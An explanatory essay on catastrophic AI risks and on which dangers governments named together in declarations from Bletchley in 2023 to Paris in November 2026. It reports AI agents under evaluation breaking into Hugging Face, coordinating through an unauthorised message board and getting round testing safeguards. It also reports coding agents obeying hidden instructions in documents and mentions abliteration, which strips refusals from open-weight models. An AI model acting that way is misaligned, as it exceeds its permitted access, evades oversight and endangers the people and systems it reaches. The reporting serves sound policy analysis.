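# Cyberattacks, Misinformation and Other Catastrophic AI Risks as Priorities for Governments

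## What makes an AI risk catastrophic?

A catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes, or helps people cause, harm on a very large scale. Since 2023, when a group of governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, officials have defended international action on AI by citing large-scale cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and mass disinformation. A cyberattack can shut down a hospital in an afternoon, while false news may take years to do measurable damage, and it is not obvious that "catastrophic" suits both. Part of the confusion arises because officials, researchers and companies use a handful of terms loosely.

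### Hazard, risk and harm

If an AI company trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, that model is a hazard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. The harm comes if, for example, the computers that hold a hospital group's patient records and run its laboratories stop working. Staff then go back to paper, ambulances drive to other towns, and some patients die. Risk combines how likely that harm is with how bad it would be.

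Some AI models can already find security flaws that people have missed for years. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, describes in its *Preliminary Report* a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets of data. The panel also reports that the makers of the Firefox browser went from 20–30 security fixes a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, after they began using advanced models. This increase is mostly good news, because attackers can't use a flaw against anyone who has installed the fix. Attackers and defenders can both use this ability, so we can infer little about the risk from the hazard alone.

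Several things must happen before an AI model's hacking ability harms a hospital. Someone must want to attack the hospital and have access to the model. They must find a flaw before the hospital's supplier fixes it, get past the other defences, and do their damage faster than the staff can restore the backups. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimates on chains of this kind. It calculates expected harm from how often someone starts the chain, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm follows. It also criticises the leading AI companies' safety frameworks for treating thresholds for what a model can do as thresholds for risk. The criticism is fair, because a model that passes a hacking threshold is a hazard, but the risk to the hospital also depends on who the attackers are and how old the hospital's software is.

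*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists four common uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. If one official calls a model "a risk", meaning a cause, and another puts the risk at 5%, meaning a probability, they may agree on every fact and still rank the dangers differently. To compare a cyberattack with an epidemic, a government needs to know how likely and how severe each would be.

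### Frontier models and open-weight models

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, with "general-purpose" meaning able to do many kinds of task. A model drops out of the frontier when better ones appear, but it remains just as good at, for example, finding flaws in hospital software. Governments concentrate on the frontier because new abilities tend to appear there first and because few organisations work there. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted 59 notable models produced in 2025 by institutions in the United States, 35 by those in China, and 13 by those in the rest of the world.

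The risk from a model depends as much on who can get hold of it as on what it can do. A model consists largely of weights, numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some companies keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. People usually call these models "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate because most developers who publish weights don't release the training data or code.

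If the hospital's attackers use a closed model, the company that runs it may notice an account probing medical software and block it. With an open-weight model, there is no account to block because the attackers run it on their own machines. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and then pass the altered copy to others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse that decision. This warning is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models itself, wrote the framework jointly with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

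The UN panel says developers of closed models have the greatest ability to prevent misuse, but calls that ability "currently insufficient". Openness also helps defenders, since the hospital's own security staff can run an open-weight model on site to search their systems for flaws while keeping patient data in the building. The largest open models need expensive hardware and considerable expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. This limit on misuse will weaken as computing gets cheaper.

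### Misuse, malfunction and gradual effects on society

There are three usual ways for AI to bring harm about, and the hospital could suffer from any of them.

The simplest kind of AI risk is misuse, in which people intend harm and AI makes it easier. For example, a criminal gang could use an AI model to break into an organization's network, lock its records and demand a ransom.

In a malfunction, nobody intends to harm the hospital. Someone gives a task to an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal on a computer with little supervision, and the agent breaks into a network because doing so helps it finish. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN panel gave two readings of the incident. One is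 that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The other, more serious reading is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, and people did stop these agents. Still, the breach shows that what looks like a cyberattack can happen without anyone intending one.

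Gradual effects on society are harder to picture because they don't begin with a distinct event such as a break-in. For example, hospitals might hand the upkeep of their networks to AI systems over ten years, while the technicians who could have restored them by hand retire. Bengio and colleagues count effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions among these. They cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. They call these effects "systemic risks", which can be confusing because European Union law uses the term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, including cyberattacks.

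The categories overlap. The UN panel cites tests in which attackers hid instructions in the documents that AI coding agents read, and the agents ran the malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. The attackers meant harm, but the attacks worked only because the agents failed to distinguish their users' instructions from a stranger's. The categories are still useful because they call for different responses. Blocking suspicious customers may stop the ransom gang, but it would not have stopped the agents that a company was testing in-house, and it would not replace a technician who has retired.

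### Sudden disasters and slow damage

If an AI system acting without human supervision shut down forty hospitals in one night and eighty patients died, few people would object to calling it a catastrophe. Forty unconnected attacks of the same kind over a year, each shutting one hospital and killing two patients, would cause the same number of deaths but would seem more like a bad year for hospitals than a catastrophe.

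Some laws reflect the same intuition. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI laws, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident". On a plain reading, this definition covers the attack on forty hospitals in one night but not the forty separate attacks.

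Declining trust fits the idea of a catastrophe even less well. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the term "epistemic erosion" for a gradual weakening of people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood. It also describes the "liar's dividend", which means that once everyone knows convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Such a decline lacks the clear date and number of victims that a disaster usually has, and AI would be only one cause among many. The available methods of measurement are also better suited to distinct disasters. Murray and colleagues designed theirs for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and they do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that cascade over time.

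Philosophers have debated whether a catastrophe must be a single event when discussing existential risk, a narrower category that covers only human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", and contrasts this with an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock triggers an irreversible collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) traces the older idea that slow processes can end badly to Nick Bostrom, who described in 2002 how evolutionary pressures might erode humanity's core values. Bostrom also noted that a slow process can still make near-term choices urgent, because those choices may determine which path the world takes.

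In the hospital's case, years of small attacks drain the budget. Experienced staff leave and nobody tests the backups. Local people have seen so many fake notices about which emergency room is open that they no longer believe the real ones. An attack that the hospital would have survived in the first year then closes it for good. The final attack gets the publicity, although most of the damage came earlier. Kasirzadeh's argument is a convincing account of how slow and sudden harm can combine, but it is weaker as a forecast because it depends on critical thresholds and leaves open where they lie.

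People more readily call sudden harm "catastrophic" than slow harm, largely because sudden harm is easier to count. That doesn't mean slow harm is smaller, but this tendency makes disinformation less likely to be listed as a catastrophic risk, since much of the harm people fear from it is slow.

### Misinformation, disinformation and information manipulation

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention of those who spread it. Disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive. Information manipulation is an organised attempt to change what people believe or do by deceptive means, and it can include true content shared under false identities. Writers on AI have not settled on a shared vocabulary. For instance, the glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines deception, manipulation and deepfakes but not misinformation or disinformation.

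Misinformation is false information spread without intent to deceive. For example, a woman might hear a false rumour that the local hospital has run out of insulin, believe it and warn her neighbours. A chatbot that invents a drug dosage also produces misinformation, since no one intended to deceive.

A week before an election, a campaign worker posts a forged video of a candidate admitting to taking bribes. The video is a deepfake, which is AI-generated audio or images of something that never happened. Posting it is disinformation, and also information manipulation if it is part of an organised effort. A voter who believes the video and forwards it is spreading misinformation in good faith. Because both people share the same file, nobody can tell disinformation from an honest mistake by examining the video alone.

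In the third case, one office runs a thousand accounts that pose as local nurses and post accurate figures about waiting times, to make it seem that nurses support a plan to close the hospital. The accounts deceive readers about who is speaking and how many of them there are. The UN panel calls this sort of AI-generated agreement "synthetic consensus". Because the figures are accurate, a fact-checker would find no errors and a law against false content would not apply.

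| Case | Misinformation | Disinformation | Information manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere false rumour | Yes | No | No |
| Forged video of a candidate | Yes | Yes, when the person posting it means to deceive | Yes, if part of an organised effort |
| True messages from fake accounts | No | No | Yes |

### Uplift and marginal risk

The last two terms concern how much difference AI makes. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with an AI model than without it. Say the hospital uses remote-login software with a well-known flaw and has not installed the fix. An attacker asks a model how to exploit the flaw, and the model supplies working instructions. The uplift is close to zero, however alarming the answer looks, because a search engine gives the same instructions on its first page of results. The model has saved the attacker a few minutes. Uplift would be large if the model found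 a flaw that nobody had reported, because no web page could have described it. Researchers measure uplift by giving people the same task with and without the model, often allowing both groups ordinary internet access, and comparing the results.

Marginal risk is the risk that one model adds to what existing tools and other available models already make possible. It can differ from uplift. For example, a company might publish a model that finds unreported flaws when an equally good one is already free to download. The new model's uplift over a search engine is large, but its marginal risk is small because attackers already had the other model.

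Everything therefore depends on the baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), an early statement of the idea, allows for several: the world as it is, or a hypothetical one in which the company had kept the same model closed. It also warns against assuming that closed models are safe, since users can get round their safeguards too. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the procedure in six steps. For the hospital, an analyst would:

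1. specify who is attacking and how;
2. estimate the danger without open models;
3. list the defences already in place, such as software updates and backups;
4. produce evidence of what the model adds;
5. ask how hard it would be to defend against that addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Researchers who applied this test in 2024 often found that evidence of added risk was lacking. Their findings predate the models that find 27-year-old software flaws, so they should not settle the question now.

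If each new model is compared only with the one before it, every release can look harmless, even if ten releases together let an amateur carry out an attack that once required a government's hackers. The California law, in the text that AGORA reproduces, partly addresses this problem. It exempts information that the public can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer can therefore cite a search engine or a library as the existing source, but not a rival's chatbot. The exemption covers only information, so it does not apply when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's systems itself.

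## Which risks have governments named together?

Governments first agreed on a list of AI dangers in November 2023, at a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Governments have since endorsed at least six more joint texts on AI, and the dangers listed differ in almost every one.

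None of these texts is law, and a government that ignores one faces no penalty. The wording still matters, because officials who set up testing programmes or channels for reporting accidents tend to build them around the dangers their leaders have already named.

### The wording at Bletchley

The signatories attributed the dangers of frontier AI to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control", in which a system does something its makers didn't want. They were "especially concerned" about such risks "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and "where frontier AI systems may amplify risks such as disinformation". They also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

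On this wording, cybersecurity and biotechnology are fields in which AI could create a danger, while disinformation is an existing danger that AI might make worse. A warning that AI might worsen an existing danger is harder to act on, because someone has to estimate the marginal risk, meaning how much harm AI would add. Suppose a propaganda office already posts ten thousand false messages a day, and AI lets it post a hundred thousand. If readers ignore the extra ninety thousand, the harm has hardly grown.

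The choice of "amplify" looks deliberate. Later in the declaration, the signatories asked developers to prevent "misuse and issues of control, and the amplification of other risks", again listing amplification separately. But the distinction is weak. Criminals broke into computers and states cultivated anthrax long before chatbots existed, so AI amplifies those dangers too. Nor did the signatories rule out that an amplified risk could be catastrophic. The sentence may have survived the negotiations because delegates could sign it whether they feared that disinformation could bring down a democracy or considered it a nuisance.

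The declaration also mentions deceptive content earlier, in a paragraph on privacy, bias and other everyday concerns. The signatories only "note" the potential for "unforeseen risks" from AI that manipulates or generates content. "Unforeseen" was an odd word to use in 2023, since deepfakes had been around for years. The declaration therefore treated disinformation as partly an everyday harm and partly a frontier danger, which made it easy to leave out once later summits concentrated on the frontier.

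### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024. The Australian government (2024) reproduces the summit's three texts under the title *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a short declaration that names no specific risks. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU listed risks in a longer statement adopted the following day.

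The ministers described two "severe risks". A model might give meaningful help to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, who want to make or use chemical or biological weapons. Or it might evade human oversight, for example by getting around its safeguards or copying itself without permission. They also mentioned "manipulation and deception", but in this passage they meant a model fooling the people who supervise it, not propaganda.

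The list no longer included disinformation or cyberattacks. The omission of cyberattacks is surprising given what happened later, and the ministers gave no reason for it. They tied the weapons risk to existing international law, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and a Security Council resolution on keeping such weapons from non-state actors. No comparable treaty bans cyberweapons, and many governments have their own hackers. The ministers may have found it easier to agree about weapons that almost every state had already renounced, though this is a guess.

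The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. This affects which dangers fit on a list, because some are easier to test for than others. A tester can ask a model for help with a nerve agent and have a chemist judge the answer, but it is much less clear what to ask to find out whether a model endangers public debate.

China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign at Seoul. Brazil and Ireland also dropped out, while Mexico and New Zealand came in.

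France and India co-chaired the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. The joint *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (copy from the Council of the European Union, 2025) is mostly about access, inequality and the diversity of the AI industry. The signatories did not repeat the warnings about cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. They did return to disinformation under a milder name, promising to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", meaning whether people can rely on the information they get.

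According to Business Standard (2025), 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the Paris statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The United Kingdom had started the series of summits fifteen months earlier.

India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers of the summit's declaration. The countries include the United States, Britain, China and Russia. The trade-off for such wide agreement was that the participants named no specific danger. On safety they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and they used the word "voluntary" ten times in a fairly short document.

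Joint texts seem to have either many signatures or a clear list of dangers, with the Bletchley Declaration as a partial exception. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both agreed to it, and it listed dangers, though vaguely. But they did so when frontier AI mostly meant chatbots, and they had little to lose by warning about its dangers.

### Evian and Geneva in the summer of 2026

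Governments jointly named cyberattacks as a risk again in June 2026, in connection with banks, when the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met at Evian in France. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), the French president listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously. Their subjects ranged from cancer to migrant smuggling, and none was about AI alone.

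The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported, has one paragraph on AI. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks, "including in the financial sector". They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information given "recent developments" in frontier models, and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. In a separate statement on geopolitics, the G7 (2026) complained about North Korea's cybercrime and cryptocurrency thefts without mentioning AI or disinformation.

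The iTnews article *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* linked the G7 talks to experts' worries about Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had developed to find flaws in code. Three days before the summit, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models, citing national security. Bitter (2026) writes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the company shut both down worldwide without advance notice.

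The other six countries therefore feared both what attackers might do with such models and that Washington could switch off the models they needed for their own defence. The leaders discussed both subjects with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. A government that puts cyberattacks on a joint list of risks may be asking for protection from attacks, access to models, or both.

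Macron said disinformation came up at Evian. According to him, "several of us" had stressed the importance of regulating AI better and labelling AI-made content, and he spoke of its effect on democracies. He also talked about keeping frontier models away from authoritarian regimes and from people who could threaten cybersecurity "or our societies". As host, Macron had reason to make the talks sound productive. But he described other points as unanimous, so "several" suggests that not everyone pressed for regulation and labelling.

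Three weeks later the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The two co-chairs summarized what they had heard, and the delegations did not negotiate a list of dangers. Recurring themes in their summary include human rights, the protection of children and gaps between countries in access to AI. The excerpt in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* begins with AI's promise for development, followed by the divides in computing power, data and skills.

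A health minister whose hospitals lack reliable electricity, let alone engineers who could run an AI model, may have a different idea of what is urgent and see a list of frontier dangers as other people's problems. UN News (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI published its first report on July 1 and that the panel's work fed into the Dialogue in Geneva. The panel's report covers frontier dangers including epistemic erosion and the security flaws that AI can find. The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

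### September 2026: the Call for Control and the Security Council

By September, governments had stopped discussing loss of control as a hypothetical, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), citing a brief by the UN panel, reports that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. At the General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

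On September 21, the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) with 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Most were presidents or prime ministers, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They asked for:

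- mandatory testing of models before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks;
- common standards and shared reporting of serious safety incidents;
- a possible new international institution, which could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The leaders didn't mention biological weapons or disinformation. They also described hacking in a new way. At Bletchley, the concern was that people might misuse AI in cybersecurity. In the Call for Control, the AI systems do the hacking themselves, so a cyberattack is also a loss of control. This makes the danger more vivid, but it leaves out ordinary criminals who use good AI models to hack, which may well be the more common problem.

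A day later the number of signatories had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The signatories were, on the whole, not the countries that build most frontier AI.

The UN Security Council met on September 23, 2026, with France in the chair. The Council had held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, a publication that tracks the Council's work. The Center on International Cooperation describes the 2026 meeting as the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems. To show that the subject belonged in a body responsible for peace and security, France argued that AI makes it easier to get dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge that can be used for peaceful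 or harmful ends, in the cyber, biological and chemical domains.

Four outside speakers briefed the Council, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what they said:

- Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, concentrated on human control. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.
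- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, named misuse, including the development of biological weapons, and loss of control.
- Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke about the July attack on his own company. He said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, a few companies and everyone else, and a few countries and the rest of the world.

Disinformation does not appear in Xinhua's account of any of the four speeches. Concentration of power appears in two of them, if we count Delangue's asymmetry, but no summit text lists it as a severe danger, perhaps because governments that host powerful companies would be implicating themselves. The speakers had interests too. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and Delangue recommended more open-source AI. Altman and Amodei asked for common standards that their own companies are well placed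 to meet. These interests don't make the speakers wrong about the dangers, but a Council member would be unwise to treat the choice of dangers as neutral.

The governments agreed on less. Shang and Tan (2026) record in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report of the meeting, that the French foreign minister urged states to write rules together within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary asked for transparency from AI companies and better protection against accidents. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted humans to keep control of AI, but said each state should decide its own controls.

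Almost everyone present could therefore endorse some form of human control. They disagreed about who should exercise it, and agreeing on a list of dangers does not resolve that disagreement.

### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have mostly dealt with each other directly. The Center on International Cooperation describes "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" as one of the main developments of September. Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the United States had announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after a summit between them. Through such a channel, one government could tell the other that an AI agent had escaped by accident before anyone mistook the incident for an attack.

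Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details and that, according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no written statement from the talks that included this agreement.

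These talks have not produced a public list of dangers like the one from Bletchley. The common ground the two governments have described consists of accidents and human control. That area is small, but it is where each side has the most to lose from the other's mistakes, because an agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can reach a server in Shanghai in under a second.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

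On November 9, nine governments and nine companies signed a joint text in Paris. The Dutch government (2026) published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, and the Élysée (2026), the office of the French president, as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security*. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Five of these governments had also joined the Call for Control. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google or Meta.

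This text has the clearest list of dangers since Seoul. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with "particular focus" on dangerous misuse, "including in the cyber and CBRN domains", and on risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

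The list also shapes what the signatories promised. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and recognised the value of sharing timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents". The developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories also acknowledged the risk from "abliteration", a way of altering an open-weight model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. These provisions suit incidents in which a model hacks or escapes, but the declaration gives no clear point of contact for an analyst who discovers, for example, a network of fake nurses on social media.

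The signatories neither mentioned disinformation nor excluded it. The word "including" leaves their list of misuses open, and they twice referred to "systemic risks" without defining them. In EU law that term covers harmful manipulation, so an official could try to argue that the signatories' wording includes disinformation. But they did not name it among the dangers they most wanted tested.

The table compares the signed texts. "Yes" means that the signatories named the danger in some form, even if they said little about it.

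| Text | Cyberattacks | Biological or chemical weapons | Loss of control | Disinformation | Who signed | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes | Yes, as "biotechnology" | Yes | Yes, as a risk that AI may amplify | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Russia |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | No | 27 countries and the EU | China, Russia |
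| Paris, February 2025 | No | No | No | Yes, as "information integrity" | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | No, only "security aspects" | No | No | No | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | None of the leading AI powers |
| G7 growth statement, June 2026 | Yes, through work for cyber experts | No | No | No | G7, supported by Egypt, Kenya and South Korea | China is not a member |
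| Call for Control, September 2026 | Yes, by AI systems themselves | No | Yes | No | 20 countries and the European Commission at first, then 21 countries | United States, China, United Kingdom, France, Japan, India |
| Paris, November 2026 | Yes | Yes, as CBRN | Yes | No | 9 governments and 9 companies | United States, China, Germany, India |

Governments jointly named cyberattacks as a risk in 2023, omitted them for more than two years, and named them prominently again from June 2026. They dropped disinformation at Seoul, included it in Paris under another name, and left it out of all four texts from 2026. The common account, in which cyberattacks steadily gained priority and disinformation steadily lost it, is therefore too simple.

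More texts may follow soon. Stanciuc notes that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement while Britain presides over the G20, a larger group that includes the United States, China, India and Russia. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) calls the proposal a "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. If the talks go as they did in New Delhi, Britain will have to choose between naming dangers and keeping every country in the talks.

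### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is governments' main attempt to agree on the facts about AI's dangers. The British government commissioned it after the Bletchley summit, and Bengio chairs it. Independent researchers write the text, with advice from experts nominated by around thirty countries and several international organisations. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in early 2025 and early 2026.

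The report reviews existing research to describe what general-purpose AI can do, which risks follow, how good the evidence is and where experts disagree. It does not recommend policies, so governments that oppose regulation and governments that favour it can both use it. At Seoul, the leaders said they would use such assessments to "guide and align" their policies where appropriate, and the ministers resolved to support further editions.

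Nobody has to act on the report, and its writers can assess only the evidence that companies and researchers make available. An annual report also goes out of date quickly in a field where the number of security fixes Firefox's developers make each month can multiply within a few months. Bengio now also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, so when the two bodies agree, their opinions are not fully independent.

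The 2026 edition discusses influence and manipulation as a way people can misuse AI, alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks. Since the scientists kept covering the subject, governments can't have stopped naming disinformation at the summits simply because their advisers told them to.

### Why disinformation faded from the list

New evidence about hacking is the best-documented reason that cyberattacks returned to the list of risks governments name together. The leaders who signed the Call for Control cited recent break-ins by AI systems, and the G7 leaders cited recent developments in frontier models when they turned to their cyber experts. But this evidence doesn't explain why governments left out disinformation. A declaration can name both risks, and the ministers at Seoul had already left out disinformation two years before the break-ins of 2026.

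The dates fit badly with the popular explanation that US policy kept disinformation out of these statements. The United States did refuse to sign the 2025 Paris statement, which mentioned information integrity, and Kratsios publicly opposed global governance in 2026. But the Biden administration signed the Seoul statement, which does not mention disinformation, eight months before Trump returned to office. The United States did not sign the Paris Declaration of November 2026, so the drafters had no US signature to lose by mentioning the subject. The French drafters may have avoided it in the hope that Washington would join later, or to make things easier for the American companies that did sign, but this is inference.

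Disputes over free speech may have mattered more than any one government's policy. Almost every state punishes ransomware attacks on hospitals, but a government may call a post disinformation when its opponents call it journalism, and a joint promise to fight falsehood could give censors an excuse. This explanation is plausible but rests on inference. The nearest thing to evidence for it is Macron's remark that only "several" leaders at Evian had stressed the labelling of AI content. The evidence against it is that the United States and China both accepted the word "disinformation" at Bletchley, in a sentence vague enough to suit them both.

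Governments may also have dropped disinformation from the summit texts because other forums cover it. In December 2023, a month after Bletchley, Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised an informal meeting of Security Council members about AI's effects on hate speech and disinformation, according to Security Council Report. The UN's scientific panel covers the subject too. But the existence of these forums doesn't show that they were the reason, and biological weapons stayed on the list at Seoul despite having a treaty and regular meetings of their own.

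The change of purpose at Seoul probably explains more than is usually recognized. Governments had listed their worries at Bletchley, but at Seoul they wanted capabilities they could define and test, with thresholds beyond which a model would need stronger safeguards. Biological weapons and escape from human oversight suited that plan. Cyberattacks did too, although the ministers left them out, and by November 2026 the signatories in Paris were planning shared tests for them. A test for disinformation is harder to design because the effect depends heavily on who spreads the message, how many people see it and what they already believe. No government has given this as its reason, so this explanation is also an inference, but it fits the date when disinformation first disappeared better than the other explanations do.

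## How could AI make a cyberattack catastrophic?

Governments again list cyberattacks among the dangers of AI, but most cyberattacks are not catastrophes. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, played a part in 48% of the breaches in the latest annual study by the telecoms company Verizon, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). A typical ransomware attack hurts one organisation for a few weeks. A catastrophe would require two things, and AI could contribute to both: attackers would have to succeed against very many targets or very important ones, and the damage would have to spread faster than people could repair it.

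### The stages of an attack

Suppose a gang wants to shut down a hospital. It first learns what software the staff use, then finds a way in, such as a flaw in the remote-login software or a stolen password. This usually gives the gang only an ordinary employee's access, so it has to gain privileges, meaning an administrator's power to change settings and switch off protections. Next it moves through the network from the first computer to the servers that hold patient records and backups. Only then can it do serious damage by locking or wiping them.

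Ransomware gangs can skip some of this work by buying stolen passwords from brokers. But Verizon found that software flaws had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way for attackers to get in, for the first time in the study's 19 years. AI probably doesn't explain the change, since the incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

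The attack works only if every stage does. Let p₁ be the chance of completing the first stage, p₂ the chance of completing the second once the first is done, and so on. The chance of completing all five is then:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

| Chance of success at each stage | Chance of completing all five | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 32 |
| 80% | 33% | 3 |
| 90% | 59% | 1.7 |
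| 99% | 95% | 1.05 |

If an attacker's chance of success at each of five stages rises from 80% to 90%, the whole attack succeeds nearly twice as often, so small gains in skill compound. But a single hard stage can keep the overall chance low. Suppose a gang attacking a hospital has a 90% chance at each of the first four stages but only a 5% chance at the last, because the hospital keeps its backups offline. The attack then succeeds 3% of the time. Perfecting the first four stages would raise that only to 5%, but a 50% chance at the last stage would raise it to 33%. AI therefore adds the most danger when it helps with the stage that used to stop the attacker.

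This arithmetic is encouraging for defenders, who need to be strong at only one stage, but attackers can try again elsewhere. If each attempt has a 33% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a gang that attacks ten similar hospitals has a 98% chance of breaching at least one.

### Four ways AI can add harm

AI can let people carry out attacks that were previously beyond them. Amateurs, small criminal groups and states with few hackers gain the most. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has judged it "highly likely" that AI tools will help a wider range of state and non-state actors break into networks. More attackers won't necessarily do much more harm, because beginners tend to attack the easiest targets.

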